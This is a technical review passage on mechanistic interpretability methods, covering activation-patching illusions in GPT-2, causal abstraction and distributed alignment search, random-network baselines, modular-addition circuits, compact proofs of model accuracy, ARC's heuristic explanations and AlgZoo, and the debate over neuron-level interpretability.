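| Diagonal between u and v | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

Patching along the diagonal changes the output because the diagonal combines u, which differs between inputs, with v, which affects the output. Patching u or v alone leaves the output unchanged, because neither has both properties. Patching both together also leaves it unchanged, even though the diagonal lies in the plane they span. Patching one direction in a component can therefore change the output even when patching the whole component does not.

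Makelov and colleagues call entries like u "causally disconnected" and entries like v "dormant". They prove that a direction has the largest effect when it combines the two in equal parts, so a search for the direction with the strongest effect can lead to such a mixture.

### A false position signal in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small's name task, the S-Inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) send the Name Movers (layers 9 to 11) a signal about the repeated name's position. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction that carries this signal. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has the intended effect on the output. They applied it to the residual stream after layer 8 and to the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP, which is not part of the known circuit.

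They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They measured how much of the right name's lead disappeared and how often the model switched to preferring the wrong name. A loss above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

Makelov and colleagues also checked for the mixture described above. An MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as its output, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions cannot affect the output. The researchers removed the part of the MLP direction that lay in these dimensions and patched again. For the residual stream direction, they removed the part that does not affect where the Name Movers attend.

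| Patch | Lead lost | Preferences switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the diagonal in the small network. It loses most of its effect without the unread part, and patching the whole MLP slightly increases the correct name's lead. In normal runs, the order of the names barely affects what this MLP contributes to the position signal, but after the patch, the order has a clear effect.

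Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search in an MLP with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The direction therefore seems to exist because of where the MLP is in the network, not because of anything the MLP has learned. The researchers expect such directions to be common because, when two layers communicate through the residual stream, any MLP between them receives the same information and can write to the same direction, even if it normally doesn't.

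There was much stronger evidence that the network uses the residual-stream direction. Among the heads and MLPs they examined, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts to it depending on the order of the names. A direction they calculated from the Name Movers' attention scores, without training it on the output, also removed more than 100% of the lead.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places that all the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, where the J-space swaps are also made. They also recommend checking what a direction does inside the network instead of relying on the final output. This check is necessary even when researchers search in the recommended places. In the small network, all the information that reaches the output passes through w, u and v, and the diagonal patch still succeeds.

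### Editing facts where they are not stored

The same thing happened with factual recall in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a separate MLP direction for each pair. Patching along a pair's direction could change the model's answer from one location to the other. The effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

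This matters for model editing, in which researchers change a model's weights to change a fact it recalls. One popular method, ROME, adds a simple matrix abᵀ to an MLP's output matrix W. A patch along d changes the MLP's output by

(source · d − base · d) × Wd.

If a equals this vector and b · base = 1, the edit changes the output by the same amount. Every patch along a single direction therefore has a matching edit. Unlike the patch, the edit affects every token the model reads, but in the experiments the two gave nearly the same predictions.

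The connection may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues had earlier been able to edit facts in layers that did not appear to store them. An edit can succeed by activating a pathway the model does not normally use, so its success is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. The reply mainly argues that the test for an illusion also flags directions that the network really uses.

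For example, the test would reject w in the small network. The network's output is w + 2v, so the only direction it reads is (1, 0, 2). By this definition, most of the direction for w, (1, 0, 0), is unread. Removing the unread part leaves (0.2, 0, 0.4), and patching along that direction moves the output only from 1 to 0.6, a fifth of the original change.

It does no better at picking out the diagonal, which keeps two fifths of its effect and so looks more genuine than w. Rescaling what remains to length 1 doesn't help, because the two directions then become identical and keep their full effect. If a direction loses its effect when the unread part is removed, that is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't conclusive without other evidence about the component. In GPT-2, that evidence includes the failure of the whole-MLP patch and the success with random weights.

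Wu and colleagues argue that these directions are features of the geometry of a network's activations. Real inputs generally cause variation in directions that later layers don't read, and Wu and colleagues see no reason for an explanation to exclude that variation.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of preferences in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the right name can lose a large percentage of its lead without the answer changing. If its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, half of the lead is gone. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but the average lead in this task is about 3.3 logits, so losing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share in writing and reading the position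 signal, so a patch to one component would rarely switch the answer.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. It only had to make the model return the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other facts. This makes the result poor evidence about how GPT-2 XL stores facts, which is close to what Makelov and colleagues warned about.

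The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, they got the intended answer 70% of the time with the residual stream and 4% with the MLP. They also found that no single head in layer 8 could carry the signal, although patching several heads together worked.

The remaining disagreement depends mostly on what the researcher wants to know. The diagonal patch correctly shows that v can control the output, and is misleading only as evidence of how the network produces its output on real data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* is a later paper on the broader problem of interventions that create unusual activations.

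### Simplified networks on new data

A simplified description can also match a network on familiar data but fail to match it on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by building the simplified networks and running them. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the type of each closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The transformers were perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

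The second layer chooses a closing bracket by attending to the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that determine this attention, either by keeping only their highest-variance dimensions or by replacing each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new arrangements.

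Another simplification had the opposite problem, because it removed a source of error that the original network has. The original spreads its attention slightly, and Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The high-variance dimensions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. That may be enough for familiar sequences, while new ones require finer distinctions that account for less of the variance. Including new kinds of sequence in the data used for the simplification might help, though not with features that matter but vary little.

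Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained to complete Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases the original network got right. In the worst case, simplifying a head that helps to repeat earlier words left predictions of repeated words unchanged 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on languages the network had not seen. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and no clear gap appeared for Java code with deeper nesting. All these networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

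*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later critique of the field's methods by Méloux and colleagues, cites evidence that circuits and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also often fail to generalise. For example, the SAE probes for harmful intent did worse on new kinds of prompt.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

DAS comes from a broader theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings. The researcher writes down an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines an alignment as something that pairs each variable with a part of the network and translates the activations there into values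 of the variable. The algorithm describes the network correctly if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

For example, a network takes four symbols and outputs yes if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. A proposed algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. On the base input A, A, B, C, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is no. On the source input D, E, F, F, the first pair is unequal. If the researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but replaces its result for the first pair with the source's, both results are "unequal" and the answer becomes yes.

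The researcher then does the same thing in the network by patching the activations aligned with "first pair equal" from the source into the base. If the algorithm and the alignment are right, the network should now answer yes. This is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Interchange interventions are a more demanding test than ablation because the network must give a particular new answer, not just perform worse.

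A variable may be spread over many neurons, so DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and then rotates back. It trains the rotation to maximize the accuracy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching individual neurons is the special case in which the rotation changes nothing.

A rotation is linear, so DAS can find only variables that the network stores in linear subspaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable in any other way, although some small recurrent networks do so with onion representations. The lack of known cases gives some support to linear methods, but researchers who search mainly with those methods would be unlikely to find exceptions.

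### Aligning almost any network with almost any algorithm

The obvious way to look for nonlinear variables is to replace the rotation with a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, under these assumptions:

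- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation and calculate the algorithm's variables itself.

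Suppose a network computes XOR of two bits, and the proposed algorithm computes AND and OR first, then answers 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. The researcher copies the value of AND from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, 0). The algorithm now has OR = 1 and AND = 1, so it answers 0. The network passes this test if the map turns the altered coordinates into some unused activation from which the network outputs 0, even if the network never computes AND.

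Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a three-layer network for the task with two pairs of symbols. Linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the separate comparisons there. Nonlinear maps, however, were nearly perfect in every layer. In a randomly initialised network, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

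They then tried the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, although those models cannot do the task. The accuracy is measured with the map in place, so the map must be supplying the missing computation.

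The maps did not always work in practice. One algorithm for the symbol task, which copies the first symbol and computes the rest in a single step, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. On the name task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

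### Choosing how flexible the map should be

A low score with a linear map is hard to interpret because the network may store the variable nonlinearly. So is a high score with an unrestricted nonlinear map, which can find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an older debate about whether a complex probe reveals what the activations contain or might instead learn the task itself. That debate never produced an agreed limit on probe complexity.

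Their results give some support to linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a formal argument that the model's representations are linear. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP was linear too, so requiring the map to be linear doesn't guarantee that the network normally uses the directions found with it.

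Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing on new names also seems useful, because a map that had scored perfectly on familiar names failed on new ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) addresses a narrower problem. It starts from a correct alignment and works out which changes to the representation would keep it correct, but it does not provide a way to tell whether the original alignment was right.

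### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

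In their simplest example, they ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised version of BERT, an early language model from Google. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations. The harder cases are results that are far better than guessing but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

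Méloux and colleagues propose a test for such cases. The researcher applies the method to the trained network, then to B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If a probe scores 80% on the trained network and at least 80% on 7 of 100 random copies, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result could easily be due to something other than training. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if the probe scores lower on all of them than on the trained network.

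They tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | The final layers are significantly better |

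Every layer of the trained BERT had looked good at detecting positive reviews when compared with random guessing. The test against a random network doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment, because it measures only what training adds. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review still reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn which of them are positive. In the experiment on places, the random copies kept Pythia's trained word vectors, which explained about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them.

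Instead of randomising all the weights, researchers can randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model, depending on which explanation they want to rule out. Makelov and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a random MLP. The nonlinear maps on the name task would also fail badly when compared with randomised copies of the model. If the trained model and all 100 random copies score 100%, p is 101/101, or 1.

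Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all do better on the trained network than on random ones. They want researchers to state which inputs and interventions an explanation covers, how large its errors are, and how much it changes with the data or the random seed. They also want researchers to report all the explanations when several fit equally well.

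More varied interventions can reduce the number of explanations that fit. Suppose a network makes two copies of its input, A and B, and outputs 1 when either copy is 1. An explanation that includes only B fits every normal run. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0. The intervention to try is obvious in this example, but finding the right ones is an unsolved problem in a large network with redundant routes that operate only in some contexts.

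## Small networks in which the remainder can be bounded

When a network has only a few thousand possible inputs, researchers can test an explanation on all of them. Some of these networks also do something simple enough that researchers can write down nearly the whole algorithm. They can then measure what this description leaves out, and sometimes prove a limit on how much error the omission could cause.

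### Addition on a circle

The best-known case comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds two angles using the identities

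cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. A second frequency, k = 5, widens this gap because each hour is then 150°, so 1 and 3 score −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

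With 113 positions, a single frequency would give the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015. The trained network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by keeping only these frequencies, by keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's neurons that carry their cosines and sines, and by removing those ten directions.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
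| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the intact network. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and the other 5% seems to hurt performance slightly. In GPT-2, by contrast, Salfati found that removing directions that accounted for just 0.1% of the variance badly damaged the predictions.

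The remainder mattered more early in training, when the same explanation would have been a poor one. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised examples, and removing the key frequencies did little harm to its performance on those examples. It came to rely on the key frequencies over the next 8,000 passes, and only afterwards lost most of what it had memorised.

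A large remainder can also come from describing a network in unsuitable terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they use few frequencies once each number is rewritten as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, which the network can do on a circle.

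### What the MLP does

Nanda and colleagues showed that products such as cos(wa)cos(wb) appear in the MLP's output, but not how ReLU units produce them. They fit 433 of the 512 neurons well with formulas containing such products, and replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. However, a good fit describes a neuron's output without explaining how the weights produce it. Because the products are higher-order effects, the unexplained step was also the main nonlinear one.

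Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step in a related network that adds modulo 59 and whose attention is fixed to weight the two numbers equally. This network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points at 270° and 150° lies in the direction of 210°, which is half the sum of the two angles. The MLP then has to double this angle to 420°, which is the same as 60°.

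Each neuron has a preferred angle φ. If the average points in direction s, the neuron's output is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), so it is most active when φ is close to s. It contributes to the answers in proportion to cos(2φ − wc), which uses twice its preferred angle. When the preferred angles are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

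∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc).

Since 2s equals w(a + b), this gives the score the network needs. For the right answer, the area is 0.67. Eight evenly spaced neurons, with one exactly at s, would give 0.79, and sixteen would give 0.69.

Yip and colleagues checked every input to the trained network and found that the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved a limit on the error from the weights, without running the network on each input, but this limit was much looser, at 48 to 70%. The proof assumes that the curve changes as steeply as possible across every rectangle and that no two errors cancel. Many errors do cancel in the trained network, but Yip and colleagues did not find a quick way to calculate how much.

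Part of what first looked like noise turned out to have a function. For most neurons, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the input. Averaging the positions of two numbers on the circle fails when they are opposite each other. On a clock, for example, 9 and 3 average to the centre, which has no direction. The network's logits should therefore be weak for such pairs, but a formula with this weakness explained 86% of the variance in the logits, compared with 98% for a formula without it.

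The cause was a small response in each neuron to twice its main frequency. Doubling the angles of 9 and 3 puts both at 180°, so their average is no longer zero, and this response strengthens the right answer when the main signal fades. Dismissing the last 4% of the variance as noise would therefore have led to a wrong account of how the network handles these pairs.

The account fits most networks of this kind. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the account requires. Within those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies.

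### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose judging an explanation by what it helps to prove. They use a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest, while a bound of 0% requires no calculation but is useless. A good explanation shortens the proof by letting the researcher handle many inputs at once. The proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

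Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the larger. It splits its attention between them, and the ratio of the larger number's share to the smaller's is multiplied by 3.44 for each step in the gap between them. It then adds 10 times each number's share to that number's logit. For 7 and 8, the shares are 22.5% and 77.5%, so the logit for 8 leads by 5.5. If the numbers differ by 2, the lead is 8.4, and it approaches 10 as the gap grows. When the two are equal, their number leads all others by 10. Since the lead depends only on the gap, 64 calculations, one for each possible gap, cover all 4,096 pairs.

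The weights also contain a remainder that could change the lead. How much the proof establishes depends on the limit that the researcher can prove for that change:

| Proved limit on the change | Pairs covered | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All 4,096 | 100% |
| 7 | All except the 126 pairs that differ by 1 | 96.9% |
| 12 | None | 0% |

If the remainder never actually changes the lead by more than 1, the network is perfect in all three cases. The lower figures only reflect how little the researcher can prove about the remainder.

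Gross and colleagues did this for 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The explanation is the same as in the example: the head attends more to larger numbers (by a factor of 3.44 per step, on average) and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
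|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use cheap limits on the errors in attention and in the direct path to the output | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average. The more varied sequences are mixtures of the simpler ones, so if the network gets all the simpler ones right, it also gets the more varied ones right. The strategy also extends to longer inputs, such as finding the largest of 20 numbers. Running every input would be infeasible there, but this strategy gave a proof of 88.4% average accuracy in under two minutes.

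Knowing more about the network can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. In the third strategy, separating each quantity's average from its variation before assuming the worst case raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. This helps because some parts of the network change little with some of the numbers. The bounds also tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation of attention more closely, though the relationship was loose.

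*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess explanations found by any method. However, the proofs directly certify only the network's accuracy. A tight bound supports an account of the network's inner steps only to the extent that the proof relies on that account, and a long proof can establish a tight bound with hardly any explanation.

### Why small errors spoil the bound

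The drop to 28.3% comes largely from errors that are tiny in practice. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The strongest pattern in the result, higher scores for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and multiplied the leftover parts together. In the network they studied most closely, this product changed the difference between any two scores by less than 2. A number's score rises by about 7 for each increase of 1 in the number, so the error is too small to matter much.

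But multiplying the matrices out takes too long for the shortest proofs. Without doing so, Gross and colleagues could prove a limit of 97 at best, and a cruder method gave 2,732. A limit of 97 is equivalent to a gap of about 14 between the numbers, so the proof cannot rule out that the head attends more to 40 than to 53.

The limit grows so quickly because worst cases multiply. A sum of 32 terms, each +1 or −1 at random, is typically about 6 in size but could be as large as 32. Multiplying four matrices of such entries takes three rounds of these sums, so a typical entry is around 180 in size, while the worst case is 32,768. To rule out the worst case, a proof has to show that the signs don't line up, and the shortest way to show this may be to do the whole multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks. If so, better interpretability would not remove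 the problem, because the errors have no structure to discover.

### Assuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work but considers proofs too strict for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC proposes replacing proofs with heuristic explanations, in which one assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but that is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern.

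For example, suppose a network fails when two errors are both +1, and each error is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest. The network fails on a quarter of inputs if the errors are independent, on half if they are always equal, and on none if they are always opposite. Without information about how the errors are related, one can prove only that the failure rate is at most a half. ARC would estimate a quarter and revise that if someone found a correlation.

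Gabriel Wu's heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of several numbers gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But a heuristic estimate can be wrong without warning. If two parts of a network interact in a way nobody has noticed, the estimate leaves out their joint effect, which could be the one that matters most for safety. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make such mistakes unlikely.

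ARC scores explanations by counting surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus whatever surprise is left once you accept it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations:

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
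|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and its two inputs are always opposite | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR gate makes the pattern much less surprising. The final explanation uses 23 bits because it involves checking 23 facts about the gates. It removes all the surprise, since one of two opposite inputs must be true. A list of all 256 outputs would also remove all the surprise, but the list would use as many bits as the surprise it removes.

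Training selects a network's weights from many possibilities, and that selection, like surprise, can be measured in bits. ARC defines full understanding as having an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the selection that produced the behaviour.

### AlgZoo

By that standard, even very small networks are hard to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

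| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network divides the inputs into six regions and uses a different linear formula in each. In four of the regions, checking which number has the larger weight is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they are, to about one part in 2,000. This mismatch implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection done by training.

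Checking regions one by one becomes impractical in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. ARC used approximate symmetries to make the 32-parameter network manageable, but the 432-parameter network needed a different approach. ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role and found five among the network's sixteen neurons. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. Others track the largest number when one position is left out, minus the latest number.

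These quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. In the sequence 3, 8, 5, the largest number is 8, but without the second position it is 5. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but that doesn't explain how the trained network does the task with only 16. ARC's descriptions of the first five of those 16 neurons are approximate, with errors that matter more as the neurons get more complex. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that ARC could not interpret.

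ARC considers this explanation incomplete because it doesn't lead to a good estimate of the network's accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as they could by running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers, with the same amount of computation. The method has to do well on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, since a single estimate could be close by luck.

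This test of an explanation is unusual because a method could pass it with calculations no person could follow, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes might find the account of the five neurons more useful than an accurate percentage. But the test prevents researchers from describing the readable neurons and ignoring the others, because errors about the others would show up in the estimate.

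### Estimates without running the network

*Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC made beating random sampling its main goal in 2025. Sampling is hard to beat on ordinary accuracy but poor for studying rare events, since a failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million samples.

ARC has since succeeded with networks that have random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method, cumulant propagation, that estimates a network's average output substantially more accurately than sampling when the layers are wide. The method carries an approximate description of all the activations at once from layer to layer. For instance, if a ReLU unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives its average output as 0.40, while an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. The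 unit's output no longer follows a bell curve, so the next layer's calculation must also account for how lopsided the distribution is and for other features of its shape.

An approach that assumes no structure suits random weights, because they have little structure to miss. Training creates relationships between weights, so ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

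In the summer of 2026, ARC ran a public contest to predict the average activations of 32-layer networks more accurately than by running them many times. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) aimed to keep the approximation stable over that many layers. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) added learned corrections to the formulas. These might improve the estimates, but they would themselves need an explanation.

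Recent progress on compact proofs is less evident. Yip and colleagues extended the method beyond attention with a bound for a single MLP layer, but the network still had only one layer and 59 possible answers.

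## Neurons and weight components, which leave no reconstruction error

ARC described its small recurrent networks in terms of their own neurons, without training a dictionary first. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers can do the same with large language models. One attraction is that the division is exact. Each neuron in an MLP has an activation a and a fixed output vector w, and the MLP adds

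a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

to the residual stream. There is no separate reconstruction, so there is no counterpart to a sparse autoencoder's error. Other methods divide the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. With either kind of division, anything that researchers can't explain must lie inside the parts or in how they combine.

### Why researchers set neurons aside

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

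The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature switches on a different pair. Each neuron then responds to three features, which may be unrelated. A later layer can identify a feature by checking whether both of its neurons are on. This scheme suits features that rarely occur together, because if one feature switches on neurons 1 and 2 while another switches on neurons 3 and 4, all six features appear to be present.

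If networks work this way, the inputs a neuron responds to mostly reflect how the network happened to pack its features, and researchers need a dictionary with more directions than there are neurons. This was a large part of the argument for sparse autoencoders. But polysemanticity doesn't prove superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including features that are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with neurons. For example, two neurons could store "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though there are only two concepts for two neurons and a rotation would separate them.

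### The case for going back

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find the image circuit that first made superposition seem likely. Cammarata (2026) now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the circuit was misread. The network appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron reads that combination.

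Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. The result held across a 300-fold range of network sizes, which is hard to reconcile with superposition. Under superposition, a smaller network should have to pack more unrelated things together, but the smaller networks' neurons instead covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

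*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that in AlexNet, another old image network, the highest-variance directions gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet also lacks the newer design features.

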